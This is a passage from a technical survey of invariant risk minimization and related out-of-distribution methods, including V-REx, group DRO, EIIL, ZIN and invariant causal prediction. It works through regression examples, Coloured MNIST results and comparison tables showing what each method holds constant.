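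The fixed classifier can even be the number 1, so that the representation outputs the prediction itself. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a vector of weights $v$ is an invariant predictor for some representation if and only if

$$
v^{\top}\nabla R^e(v) = 0 \quad\text{for every environment } e.
$$

The left-hand side is the slope of the risk as we scale all the predictions together. The condition is necessary because rescaling can't improve a classifier that is optimal on its representation. It is sufficient because, when it holds, the gradients $\nabla R^e(v)$ are all at right angles to $v$, so we can choose a representation that keeps $v$ and discards every direction in which a gradient points. On this representation, $v$ can't be improved in any environment. For the $X_1$ rule, both gradients point along $X_2$, so the representation discards $X_2$.

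Squaring this slope gives the penalty in IRMv1:

$$
\min_\Phi\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\Big(\tfrac{d}{dw}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\Big)^2\Big].
$$

The formula also applies to other convex losses, such as the log loss, where $w$ multiplies the model's scores. The penalty is then positive if making the model more or less confident in all its predictions would lower the risk in some environment. In the cow example, a model that uses only the background learns from the pooled data to predict with 85% confidence, which is too high in the first country and too low in the second.

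In practice, programs estimate the slope from small random batches of examples. Squaring one noisy estimate would make the penalty too large on average, so the method multiplies the estimates from two separate batches.

### The regression example, solved

For a prediction $f = v_1X_1 + v_2X_2$ and the squared loss, the slope under rescaling is $2(E[f^2]-E[fY])$. If we insert the averages for an environment with variance $s$ and set the slope to zero, we get

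$$
s\,\big(v_1 + 2v_2 - v_1^2 - 2v_1v_2 - 2v_2^2\big) = v_2^2 .
$$

With one environment, the solutions form an ellipse. For $s=10$, it passes through both the $X_1$ rule, $(1,0)$, and the least-squares solution, $(1/11, 10/11)$, so a single environment can't rule out using $X_2$. With a second environment at $s=20$, the bracket must equal both $v_2^2/10$ and $v_2^2/20$, which is possible only if $v_2=0$. This leaves $v_1 = v_1^2$, so $v_1$ is 0 or 1. The solution $(0,0)$ always predicts 0 and has an average risk of 30, while $(1,0)$ has an average risk of 15, so IRM picks $(1,0)$.

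This is the solution of the constrained problem, but IRMv1 has a finite penalty weight. Minimising its objective for the two environments, with unlimited data, gives:

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Weight on $X_2$ |
|---|---|
| 0 (pooled) | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.23 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.026 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.0027 |

The two ellipses touch at $(1,0)$ without crossing, so if we give $X_2$ a small weight $b$ and adjust $v_1$ to match, we violate each condition by an amount proportional to $b^2$. The penalty squares these violations and is about $0.8\lambda b^4$, whereas the total risk falls by about $60b$. For any $\lambda$, the reduction in risk is larger than the penalty when $b is small enough, so the solution always keeps some weight on $X_2$. Making that weight about ten times smaller takes a thousandfold increase in $\lambda$.

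Like pooled training, IRMv1 therefore has an infinite worst-case loss in this example at every finite $\lambda$, but the practical difference between them is large. With $\lambda = 10^6$, the fitted rule does worse than the $X_1$ rule only when $X_2$ shifts by more than about 33. A shift of 4 is enough to make the pooled rule do worse.

Sampling error is a more serious problem. Because the ellipses only touch at $(1,0)$, a small error either separates them, leaving no exact solution near the $X_1$ rule, or makes them cross at two points, one on each side of $(1,0)$. With 10,000 examples from each environment, the weight on $X_2$ at these crossings is typically about 0.4 in size. The error is this large because the environments are too similar. A regression on $X_2$ alone gives it a weight of 0.95 in one and 0.98 in the other. The code that Arjovsky and colleagues published for this example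 instead uses variances of 0.01 and 1, which reduce the typical error to about 0.01.

### Why the penalty shrinks style gradually

Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, find the same kind of gradual shrinkage in a different model, where the weight on a style feature is a product of two trained parameters, $\beta = w\theta$, as in a very simple two-layer network. They use the physics of phase transitions to compare penalties when this weight is small. Penalties with terms of degree two in the parameters can remove a feature completely at a finite strength, while those that start at degree four only shrink it.

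With half the squared error as the loss, the IRMv1 penalty for a single feature is $(q\beta^2 - c\beta)^2$, where $\beta = w\theta$, $q$ is the average of the squared feature, and $c$ is the average of the feature times the label. Its lowest-degree term in $w$ and $\theta$ is $c^2w^2\theta^2$, which has degree four. It also has a negative term of degree six and a positive term of degree eight. Wang and colleagues predict that these two terms can make the style weight change unevenly as $\lambda$ grows, with sudden drops at large values. They saw such irregular paths in small networks.

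The cow example suggests why. Let the model's score be $\theta$ times the background, where green is coded as 1 and sand as $-1$. Pooled training gives $\theta = 1.73$. The IRMv1 penalty, before multiplying by $\lambda$, is 0.015 at that value, 0.036 at $\theta = 0.8$ and zero at $\theta = 0$. So a model that starts from the pooled solution and gradually relies less on the background must pass through values of $\theta$ where the penalty is more than twice as large as at the start.

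In these experiments, methods that penalise differences in average features between environments completely removed the shortcut at a finite penalty strength, but stronger penalties also damaged stable features. This damage began at a weaker penalty with 256 examples per environment than with 8,192.

### Tests on artificial regressions

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on a larger version of the regression problem, with ten causes and ten effects of $Y$. They combined three two-way choices to create eight variants: hidden variables either influenced all the other variables or were absent, the noise that changed between environments was either in $Y$ or in its effects, and the method received either the causes and effects themselves or a scrambled mixture of them. Each experiment drew 1,000 samples from three environments, one of which was used to choose $\lambda$.

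IRMv1 estimated the weights more accurately than the alternatives in all eight variants, and in most of them its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than those of pooled training. The comparison also included invariant causal prediction, an older method that uses statistical tests to decide which inputs are direct causes of $Y$. It usually rejected most of the inputs, so its errors were small on the effects, whose weights should be zero, and large on the causes.

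### Coloured MNIST

The best-known test of IRM uses images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 another, then flipped each label with probability 25%. They coloured each image red or green according to its final label, but made the colour disagree with that label in 20% of cases in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

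A rule that recognises the digit's shape perfectly is right 75% of the time in every environment. A rule that uses only colour is right 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but 10% of the time in the test environment. As in the regression example, the nuisance feature, here colour, is the better predictor in training.

The table shows the accuracy of small fully connected networks, averaged over ten runs.

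| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM (pooled training) | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |

The pooled network did far worse than chance in the test environment. The colour rule achieves 85% accuracy in the training environments, and no rule can do better on new images from them. The pooled network's training accuracy was above 85%, so it had probably also memorised some of the flipped labels. IRM's training accuracy was almost 17 percentage points lower than the pooled network's, but its test accuracy was about 50 points higher. That was within about 6 points of the greyscale network, which can't use colour.

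IRM didn't remove colour completely. A model that ignored colour should have about the same accuracy everywhere, as the greyscale network does, but IRM lost 4 points between training and test. "Invariant Risk Minimization" plots how often each score was correct, and the three environments agree closely except at extreme scores. The paper suggests this may be because too few images have such scores to estimate the differences.

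The task suits IRM well. Only one nuisance feature changes, its strength differs clearly between the two training environments, and label noise makes shape less useful than colour. The experiment shows that IRM can remove a shortcut from an image classifier without anyone identifying it first, but it is weak evidence about ordinary photographs, where nobody controls these conditions.

### IRM Games

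Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, handle the constraint differently. They give each environment its own classifier and use the average of these classifiers for every prediction. They then update the classifiers one at a time, changing each to lower the average's risk in its own environment while the others stay fixed.

This is a game in which the environments are the players. At a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing its own move alone. Ahuja and colleagues prove that the averages at equilibrium are exactly the invariant predictors, provided that sums and multiples of allowed classifiers are also allowed. Suppose two environments have classifiers $w^1$ and $w^2$, and another allowed classifier $w'$ has a lower risk in the first environment than their average. The first environment can then switch to $2w' - w^2$, which makes the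 average equal to $w'$. So if neither environment can lower its risk by switching, the average must be optimal in both. Unlike the derivation of IRMv1, this argument also covers nonlinear classifiers.

But the theorem doesn't guarantee that taking turns leads to an equilibrium, or that one exists for a given representation. In the regression example, no equilibrium exists when linear classifiers use both inputs. The first environment's update moves the average to $(1/11, 10/11)$, the second's moves it to $(1/21, 20/21)$, and the updates keep alternating forever while the individual classifiers drift further apart. An equilibrium requires a representation that drops $X_2$.

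Ahuja and colleagues saw similar oscillations in neural networks. On coloured pictures of clothing, the average classifier's training accuracy swung between about 88%, when the classifier relied heavily on colour, and 75%, when it hardly used colour. They stopped training in the low-accuracy state, using a threshold they chose by looking at the accuracy plot, so the method's success depends partly on the stopping rule.

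"Invariant Risk Minimization Games" tests one version of its method that trains the representation and a simpler one that uses the input unchanged. A second theorem supports the simpler version by showing that it can find every suitable invariant predictor that an invertible representation allows. However, an invertible representation keeps all the information in the input, including the colour, so the theorem doesn't explain how this version avoids using colour.

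On the paper's own copy of Coloured MNIST, test accuracy was 59.9% for the simpler game, 49.1% for the other and 62.8% for IRMv1. On the clothing images, it was 69.3%, 70.2% and 55.3%, respectively. The games' accuracy varied less between runs. On Coloured MNIST, the standard deviation was about 3 percentage points for each game and 9.6 for IRMv1.

### Newer versions of the penalty

Recent work has concentrated on a weakness of the gradient penalty, which is that it is small whenever the training risk is small. In *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) prove that if the total training risk is at most $\delta$, the squared slope in each environment is at most $2L\delta$, where $L$ limits how fast the slope can change. This is because a risk can't be negative, so it can't have a steep slope when it is close to zero.

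A model with a very low training risk therefore has a very low penalty, whichever features it uses. This is a problem for large networks, which can often memorise their training data. Once a network fits every example almost perfectly, rescaling its scores barely changes its risk in any environment, so the IRMv1 penalty is about the same whether the network uses shape or colour.

Yoshida and Slavakis change the penalty by squaring the slope for each example before averaging, so that positive and negative slopes no longer cancel. They then give more weight to environments with a large penalty. One version, mm-IRMv1, can give environments with smaller penalties a negative weight. With two environments and a minimum weight of $-1$, it uses twice the larger penalty minus the smaller one. The other version, v-IRMv1, adds the variance of the penalties across environments.

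In regressions with five causes and five effects, the average squared error of IRMv1's weights on the causes rose from 0.49 to 1.42 as the training environments became more alike. The true weights were all 1, so setting the estimated weights to zero would have given an error of 1. The corresponding errors for mm-IRMv1 were 0.22 and 1.01, so it helped a good deal when the environments differed but not enough when they were very similar. On Coloured MNIST with a larger network, v-IRMv1 raised test accuracy from 64.7% to 68.1%. On PACS and VLCS, two benchmarks that combine pictures from several sources, the differences between v-IRMv1 and IRMv1 were well within the variation between runs.

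Unlike the old penalty, the new one also need not be zero for an invariant predictor. In the regression example with variances of 10 and 20, the average squared slope per example for the $X_1$ rule is 400 in the first environment and 1,600 in the second, because $Y$ is noisy. For the pooled rule, it is only about 73 and 148. Both versions of the penalty therefore favour the pooled rule. The method does improve results in the experiments, but IRM's justification no longer applies to it.

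*diffIRM* (2025), a method for forecasting on networks such as road systems, uses a penalty that doesn't involve gradients. It trains a separate predictor for each environment and penalises the shared predictor's excess loss over these predictors. This excess is zero exactly when the shared predictor is optimal in every environment, but it can also be very small when the environments are similar. In the regression example, the pooled rule's risk exceeds the lowest possible risk by only 0.009 in one environment and 0.005 in the other. To address this, diffIRM trains a component to generate environments by altering the environmental features in ways that raise the risk. Cheng et al. (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, also build their own environments, using sets of reasoning problems with the same logical structure.

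### Questions that the method leaves open

Even in its practical form, IRM is a non-convex problem, so gradient descent can end at different solutions depending on where it starts. For linear models with the squared loss, each environment's condition defines an ellipsoid, and the points that satisfy all the conditions can form several separate pieces. One piece always contains the useless predictor $v=0$. The risk term favours better solutions but doesn't guarantee that training reaches them.

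IRMv1 also checks much less than the original condition requires. Equal conditional expectations mean that the average label must match across environments at every value of the representation, whereas IRMv1 checks one slope per environment. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of a representation that is always zero. Every linear classifier then predicts zero and the penalty vanishes, even if the average label is not zero and differs between environments. The risk term normally rules this predictor out. They ask whether neither term rules out some other non-invariant predictors, and how to build penalties for nonlinear classifiers. Their plots for Coloured MNIST suggest that such penalties could help, because the relation between the score and the probability of the label didn't always have the shape their classifier assumes.

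A model that is too simple can make invariance useless. Suppose $Y = X^2$, where $X$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and a variance that differs between environments. $X$ is the only cause of $Y$ and determines it exactly, but the only invariant rule of the form $vX$ has $v=0$. In the paper's closing dialogue, one student suggests using cross-validation to lower the penalty and falling back on ERM.

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear models, invariance across sufficiently many and varied training environments extends to all environments. They tried to extend this result to nonlinear representations by assuming that each environment removes one degree of freedom from the set of solutions, but could not prove that the assumption usually holds. IRM's success on Coloured MNIST is therefore an experimental result that no theorem supports. In 2026, Lopez-Paz said there was limited evidence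 that IRM is better than ERM, partly because the optimisation is difficult and partly because each label provides only a few bits of information for learning what is invariant.

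## What exactly should stay constant, and what data does each answer need?

IRM requires the expected label given the features to be the same in every environment. Other methods hold something else constant, such as the distribution of the features or the size of the errors. These requirements can select different features from the same data.

### Five requirements and one regression

In the earlier three-variable regression, $X_1$ causes $Y$, $Y$ causes $X_2$, and the noise variance $s$ is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. For each requirement, the table shows the quantity to compare and its value in each environment.

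| What must stay constant | In symbols | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of the features | $P_e(\Phi)$ | variance 10 and 20 | variance 21 and 41 | neither |
| Distribution of the features given the label | $P_e(\Phi \mid Y)$ | variance 5 and 10 | variance 1 and 1 | $X_2$ |
| Expected label given the features | $E_e[Y \mid \Phi]$ | slope 1 and 1 | slope 0.95 and 0.98 | $X_1$ |
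| Distribution of the residuals | $P_e(Y - \hat Y)$ | variance 10 and 20 | variance 0.95 and 0.98 | neither |
| Risk | $R^e$ | 10 and 20 | 1 and 1 | $X_2$ |

The last row compares the rules $\hat Y = X_1$ and $\hat Y = X_2$. Only IRM's requirement selects the cause. Two of the others select the nuisance feature because its relation to $Y$ is constant in the training data.

However, Arjovsky and colleagues designed this example to motivate IRM, and the result depends on what differs between the environments. Suppose instead that the noise in $Y$ has variance 10 in both, but in the second environment the variance of $X_1$ doubles and the instrument adds 3 to every reading. The risk of the $X_1$ rule is 10 in both environments, while that of the $X_2$ rule rises from 1 to 10. Matching residuals or risks now selects $X_1$ too. No requirement is right for all data, so people have to choose one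 based on what they expect to change.

### Matching the features

Feature matching learns a representation that has the same distribution in every environment, often through adversarial training. This trains a second network to predict the environment from the features, and trains the main network to produce features that prevent this. Feature matching doesn't need labels from every environment, so people can apply it to a new hospital that has scans but no diagnoses.

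Requiring a feature to have the same distribution in every environment fails when the distributions of the true causes differ across environments. In the regression, no linear feature has the same variance in both environments. A nonlinear network could keep only the sign of $X_1$ or of $X_2$, since each is positive half of the time in both environments, but training would favor $X_2$ because it is the better predictor.

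Krueger and colleagues (2020) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* that changing class frequencies cause another problem. Suppose 10% of the patients in one hospital are ill and 40% in another. A classifier that uses matched features flags the same share of patients in both. Its error rate in each hospital is at least the difference between the share it flags and the share who are ill, so the two error rates add up to at least 30 percentage points, however clear the scans are.

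Conditional matching avoids this by comparing feature distributions only among examples with the same label, $P_e(\Phi \mid Y)$. It therefore needs labels from every environment, and it is harder to apply to a continuous label because few examples share exactly the same value. CoRe holds both the label and the individual constant.

### Class balance and the direction of causation

Even a perfectly stable core feature can fail IRM's requirement if the class frequencies change. Suppose a core feature is positive or negative and agrees with the label 75% of the time, in both classes and in every environment. If the classes are balanced, a positive feature means a positive label with probability 75%. If 90% of labels are positive, Bayes' rule gives

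$$
\frac{0.9 \times 0.75}{0.9 \times 0.75 + 0.1 \times 0.25} \approx 0.96 .
$$

Even when the feature is negative, the label then has a 75% probability of being positive, compared with 25% when the classes are balanced. The distribution of the feature given the label hasn't changed, so conditional matching accepts this feature while IRM rejects it.

Now suppose the feature causes the label. The label agrees with the feature 75% of the time whatever the feature's value, and the feature is positive in 50% of examples in one environment and 90% in the other. The expected label given the feature is the same in both environments, so the feature meets IRM's condition. But among examples with a positive label, the share with a positive feature is 75% in one environment and 96% in the other, by the same calculation with the roles of feature and label reversed, so the feature fails the condition for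 conditional matching.

This is why the direction of causation between labels and images matters. Krueger and colleagues note that assuming a constant $P(X \mid Y)$ makes sense when the label causes the input, as in Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's graph. If annotators derive the labels from the images, a constant $P(Y \mid X)$ is more plausible, at least as long as they follow the same rules.

When the label causes the features, reweighting every environment to balanced classes removes the conflict, because a constant $P(\Phi \mid Y)$ then implies a constant $E[Y \mid \Phi]$. At deployment, the classifier still needs the correct class frequencies. When the feature causes the label, the same reweighting does harm. In the environment where the feature is positive in 90% of examples, it lowers the probability of a positive label given a positive feature from 75% to 56%, while the balanced environment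 stays at 75%. IRM would then reject the feature because the two probabilities differ.

The conflict matters less if the core feature predicts the label almost perfectly. If the two agree 99% of the time instead of 75%, raising the share of positive labels from 50% to 90% only raises the probability of a positive label from 99% to 99.9% when the feature is positive, and from 1% to 8% when it is negative.

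In Coloured MNIST, shape causes the label, so IRM's requirement still holds when the mix of digits changes. Even so, the requirement can be hard to impose on a network. When Krueger and colleagues made the mix of classes very different in the two training environments, none of 340 random settings of IRM did better than chance on the test data, and only 4.4% of the settings of their own method did.

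### Matching the residuals

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, proposed invariant causal prediction, the method that IRM builds on. It applies to data with a list of measured variables and tries to find which of them are direct causes of $Y$. For each subset $S$ of the inputs, it tests whether some weights $\gamma$, with zeros outside $S$, satisfy

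$$
Y^e = X^e\gamma + \varepsilon^e, \qquad \varepsilon^e \sim F, \qquad \varepsilon^e \text{ independent of } X_S^e
$$

in every environment $e$, where the noise distribution $F$ may not change. (A constant term is also allowed.) The direct causes satisfy this condition if the environments differ only through interventions on variables other than $Y$ and no hidden variable affects both $Y$ and its causes. One version of the test fits a regression to the pooled data and checks whether the residuals have the same mean and variance in each environment.

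Several subsets may pass, so the method reports only the variables that all of them contain. If each test wrongly rejects a valid subset at most 5% of the time, the true set of causes passes with probability at least 95%. When it passes, every reported variable belongs to it, so the probability of reporting a false cause is at most 5%. The method may still miss true causes or report nothing.

Peters and colleagues compared invariant causal prediction with other methods on data from 100 kinds of simulated linear systems. Invariant causal prediction kept the probability of reporting a false cause at 5% or below, while every other method had a probability of at least 40% in some settings. Because of this caution, it was best at finding the exact set of causes in only 23 settings, compared with 54 for a method that relies on non-Gaussian noise.

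The experimenter doesn't have to know which variables an intervention changed, only which environment each example belongs to. But the number of subsets to test doubles with each additional input, so 20 inputs give over a million. For a dataset with 6,170 yeast genes, Peters and colleagues first picked ten candidate causes for each gene and tested subsets of at most three, which leaves 176 subsets per gene. The method also doesn't suit raw images, since no single pixel causes the label.

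If the label causes the features, as in Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's graph, none of the image's features is a cause of the label. Invariant causal prediction then has no features to select, even though the image contains useful and stable ones.

In the regression with noise variances 10 and 20, the method's assumption is false because the noise in $Y$ changes. With unlimited data, the method rejects all four subsets and reports no causes. With only a few hundred examples from each environment, the outcome is usually worse. The tests easily detect that the residual variance of the $X_1$ rule doubles, but they usually miss the small changes in the two regressions that include $X_2$. Both of those subsets pass, so the method reports $X_2$ as a cause.

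A version for data with hidden variables drops the requirement that noise be independent of the inputs. It only requires weights $\gamma$ that make the distribution of $Y - X\gamma$ the same in every environment. In the example, this version selects $X_2$ even with unlimited data, because $Y - X_2$ has variance 1 in both environments. For cases where an intervention may have affected $Y$ itself, Peters and colleagues suggest accepting a subset if it passes in all but a few environments, which requires many environments.

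IRM's requirement is weaker because it compares only the average label for given features, not the label's whole distribution. The noise in a continuous label can therefore change without violating the requirement. For a label coded 0 or 1, the average determines the whole distribution, so IRM and the nonlinear version of invariant causal prediction apply the same condition. They still differ in how they obtain features, because IRM learns them and invariant causal prediction chooses them from a list of variables.

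### Matching the risk

Risk extrapolation, the proposal of Krueger and colleagues, requires only that the risk be the same in every environment. Its practical version, V-REx, adds the variance of the risks to the training objective:

$$
\min_\theta\; \sum_{e} R^e(\theta) + \beta\, \mathrm{Var}\big(R^1(\theta), \dots, R^m(\theta)\big).
$$

The V-REx variance penalty is simple to compute and works with any model. In Coloured MNIST, the colour rule has error rates of 20% and 10% in the training environments, while the shape rule has 25% in both. A strong variance penalty therefore favours the shape rule. With the settings Arjovsky and colleagues used for IRM, V-REx reached a test accuracy of 68.7%, compared with 66.9% for IRM.

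In the regression, V-REx does the opposite of what it should. The risk of the rule $aX_1 + bX_2$ is

$$
R^e = s\big[(1-a-b)^2 + (1-b)^2\big] + b^2,
$$

which is the same for $s=10$ and $s=20$ only if the bracket is zero, that is, if $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. As $\beta$ grows, the weight on $X_2$ rises from 0.94, its value under pooled training, to 1. Krueger and colleagues report that V-REx performs poorly in regressions of this type, where the noise in $Y$ differs between environments.

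V-REx penalises differences in risk between environments, whether they come from a bad model or a harder task. If one camera is often in fog, even an ideal classifier makes more mistakes there than elsewhere, and V-REx can equalise the risks by making predictions for the clear pictures worse. But the same sensitivity helps if the errors in one environment come from too little data or too simple a model, because V-REx then gives that environment more weight. When only the distribution of the inputs changes, the full input already satisfies IRM's requirement, so that requirement gives no reason to depart from pooled training.

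Two theorems describe when equal risks identify the causes. Both assume that the inputs include every direct cause of $Y$, that the environments differ only through interventions on the inputs, and that the lowest achievable expected loss is the same at every input. For a linear system, it is then enough to have three environments for each input variable, each fixing that variable at a different value. For example, keep the variances of $X_1$ and of the noise in $Y$ at 10 and set the instrument reading to a constant $x$. The risk is then

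$$
10(1-a)^2 + 10 + b^2x^2 .
$$

The risk is the same at $x = 1$ and $x = -1$ for any $b$, but a third value with a different magnitude makes the risks unequal unless $b = 0$. Setting $X_1$ to three values in the same way forces $a = 1$. The other theorem covers nonlinear systems but requires equal risks under every possible intervention on the inputs. The original example meets neither theorem's conditions, because nobody intervenes on $X_2$ in the training environments and the noise in $Y$ changes.

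### Minimising the worst training risk

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) also uses the risk in each environment, but it doesn't ask for anything to stay constant. It minimises

$$
\max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} R^e(\theta)
= \max_{\substack{\lambda_e \ge 0\\ \sum_e \lambda_e = 1}} \sum_e \lambda_e R^e(\theta).
$$

The two sides are equal because a weighted average is never larger than its largest term. Group DRO therefore protects against all mixtures of the training environments, but only those. In Coloured MNIST, it selects the colour rule, whose worst training error is 20%, over the shape rule, whose worst is 25%. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, its test accuracy was 22.3%, not much better than the 17.1% from pooled training.

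The other version of risk extrapolation, MM-REx, allows the weights $\lambda_e$ to be negative, down to a chosen limit. In the earlier example with cows in different countries, the shares of cow pictures with a green background are 80% and 90% in the two training countries. Weights of 8 and $-7$ combine these into $8 \times 0.8 - 7 \times 0.9 = 0.1$, the share in the third country. Mixtures with positive weights can only reach shares between 80% and 90%. Negative weights can also produce "distributions" with negative probabilities, so MM-REx guards against some cases that could not actually happen.

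Arjovsky and colleagues claim that robust training of this kind is equivalent to ERM with reweighted environments. They allow a baseline $r_e$ for each environment and minimise $\max_e\,[R^e(f) - r_e]$. This is the same as finding the smallest number $M$ such that $R^e(f) - r_e \le M$ for all $e$. Under the usual regularity conditions for constrained problems, the solution has multipliers $\lambda_e \ge 0$ that add up to 1 and satisfy

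$$
\sum_{e} \lambda_e \nabla R^e(f) = 0 .
$$

At the group DRO solution, the slope of the weighted training loss is zero, and only environments with the highest risk, after subtracting any baseline, can have positive weight. In the regression without baselines, the noisier environment always has the higher risk, so group DRO fits that environment and gives $X_2$ a coefficient of 0.95. Using the variance of $Y$ as the baseline shifts all the weight to the other environment, where the coefficient on $X_2$ is 0.91.

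The equivalence holds for convex losses because any point with zero slope minimises the weighted loss, but for neural networks such a point may be another kind of stationary point. Suppose three models have risks of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6) in two environments. Group DRO picks the third. Reweighted ERM never does, because under any weights one of the other two has an average risk of at most 0.5. The claim is therefore weaker for networks than the word "equivalent" suggests, although this doesn't make group DRO a search for invariance.

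Group DRO can still be useful despite this equivalence, because reweighting can be enough if the groups are right. If each group is a combination of label and background, such as cows on sand, the background does not predict the label in the mixture that gives all four combinations equal weight. Group DRO can then remove the advantage of the shortcut, but someone must first identify the nuisance feature and record it for every training picture. If the groups are countries instead, the background remains correlated with the label in every mixture.

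In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) observe that group DRO has little left to improve when a large network fits its training data perfectly, because the loss is then near zero in every group. The errors on rare groups appear only on new data. Combining group DRO with an unusually strong weight penalty or early stopping raised accuracy in the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks.

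### When nobody recorded the environments

Apart from methods that use groups of the same object, everything so far requires a record of where each example came from. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, try to reconstruct environments from pooled data. Their method, EIIL, first trains an ordinary ERM model as a reference. It then keeps this model fixed and assigns each example to an environment with probability $q_i(e)$, choosing the assignment that makes the IRMv1 penalty as large as possible:

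$$
\max_q\; \left\| \nabla_w\, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N q_i(e)\, \ell\big(w\cdot\tilde\Phi(x_i),\, y_i\big)\Big|_{w=1} \right\| .
$$

Here $\tilde\Phi$ is the reference model. Finally, IRM or group DRO trains a new model on the inferred environments.

If the reference model uses only colour, the assignment that most strongly violates invariance puts the images whose colour matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other. Colour then matches the label 100% of the time in one environment and 0% in the other, a much larger difference than the 80% and 90% in the original environments. On Coloured MNIST, EIIL followed by IRM reached 68.4% test accuracy, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the original environments, though results varied by more than 2 points between runs. On Waterbirds, EIIL followed by group DRO raised accuracy in the worst subgroup from 60.3% to 78.7%. Group DRO with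 the true subgroups reached 84.6%.

Splitting by agreement with the label can also make a core feature's relationship with the label differ between environments. This doesn't happen in Coloured MNIST because the colour agrees with both labels equally often. Suppose instead that 95% of cows stand on grass but only 60% of camels stand on sand. With equal numbers of each animal, the environment of matching pictures is 61% cows and the other is 11% cows. When a core feature that agrees with the label 75% of the time indicates a cow, the animal is a cow with probability 83% in one environment and 27% in the other, so IRM would reject the feature. To avoid this problem when splitting one dataset into environments for invariant causal prediction, Peters and colleagues require that the variable used for the split be neither the label nor anything the label affects. A variable settled before the label,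 such as the date of a scan, is allowed.

EIIL also depends on the reference model relying on the spurious feature. Creager and colleagues varied the share of flipped labels in Coloured MNIST. With less than 10% flipped, shape predicts the label better than colour does, so the reference model relies on shape. EIIL then builds environments in which shape looks unstable, and the final model does poorly on a task that ordinary ERM handles well.

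Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that this is a limit on every method that sees only pooled inputs and labels. Their example has a binary label and two binary features, and two different processes can generate the same data:

- $X_1$ is a cause of the label and agrees with it 75% of the time everywhere, while $X_2$ agrees with it 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
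- $X_2$ is a cause of the label and agrees with it 85% of the time everywhere, while $X_1$ agrees with it 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

In either case, if we pool equal amounts of data from both environments, $X_1$ agrees with the label 75% of the time, $X_2$ agrees 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. The two pooled distributions are identical, so no algorithm can tell from them which feature is stable, even with more data or a larger network. A general theorem extends this result to other distributions.

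Lin and colleagues tested this by building a dataset of digits in which colour is stable and shape is not. With the environments recorded, IRM reached a test accuracy of 84.7%. Pooled training reached 80.1%, because colour was also the better predictor. EIIL reached only 17.8%, because it relies on the assumption that the feature used by pooled training is the one to remove. On the original Coloured MNIST, where that assumption is right, their EIIL results were similar to those of Creager and colleagues.

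*ZIN*'s solution is to use additional information $Z$ about each example, such as its date, location or camera settings. A network $\rho$ computes from $Z$ how strongly each example belongs to each of $K$ environments. The method then solves

$$
\min_{w,\Phi}\;\max_{\rho,\,w_1,\dots,w_K}\; R(w,\Phi) + \lambda\sum_{k=1}^K \big[R_{\rho_k}(w,\Phi) - R_{\rho_k}(w_k,\Phi)\big].
$$

The bracketed term measures how much a classifier trained for environment $k$ alone would beat the shared classifier $w$. The maximisation is over splits of $Z$, and the representation has to keep the largest such advantage small.

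Suppose $Z$ reveals the two environments in the example where $X_1$ is stable. A classifier that uses only $X_2$ has a log loss of 0.42, compared with 0.56 for one that uses only $X_1$. Environment-specific classifiers improve on the shared $X_2$ classifier by only 0.01 on average, so $\lambda$ must be at least 14 before optimizing the objective selects the stable feature.

$Z$ must contain information about how the nuisance feature changes, but no information about the label beyond what the core features provide. The date of a scan may meet both conditions, but the ward where a patient went after diagnosis fails the second, because splitting by ward changes the share of ill patients among those with the same scan. *ZIN* gives necessary and sufficient conditions for its method to identify the invariant features in a fairly general setting.

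Some later methods still use only pooled inputs and labels. *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) updates the inferred environments and the invariant model in turn, so that each can improve the other. The impossibility result also applies to this method, so any success depends on an assumption about which features vary.

Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, address the strength of the penalty. They build on an interpretation of the penalties in IRM and *ZIN* as forms of total variation, a measure of how much a function changes over its domain that people also use to remove noise from images. Here the function is the risk, and the penalty measures how much it changes with the classifier. Replacing the squared slope with its absolute size gives

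$$
\min_\Phi\; E_w\big[R(w\circ\Phi)\big] + \lambda\,\big(E_w\big[|\nabla_w R(w\circ\Phi)|\big]\big)^2 .
$$

Their paper states that this objective doesn't generally carry over to new environments without further conditions, because the training environments may be too similar and $\lambda$ is fixed. They therefore make $\lambda$ a function of the representation's parameters and train it to increase the penalty while training the representation to lower the total. This did better than a fixed $\lambda$ in most of their experiments. They prove that at a solution, the penalty is at its maximum for the chosen representation, and no other representation has a lower total when its own penalty is maximized. The theorem doesn't establish that the solution ignores nuisance features. A stronger penalty can't reveal a change that the training environments don't contain, and the version for unrecorded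 environments still needs additional information like that in *ZIN*.

### The methods compared

| Method | What it holds constant | Data needed | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature matching | Distribution of the features | Environments; labels from only some of them | Causes or class frequencies change |
| Conditional matching | Distribution of the features given the label | Environments and labels | Features cause the label and their frequencies change |
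| IRM | Expected label given the features | Environments and labels | Label causes the features and class frequencies change |
| Invariant causal prediction | Distribution of the residuals | Environments, labels and a short list of measured variables | Noise in the label changes |
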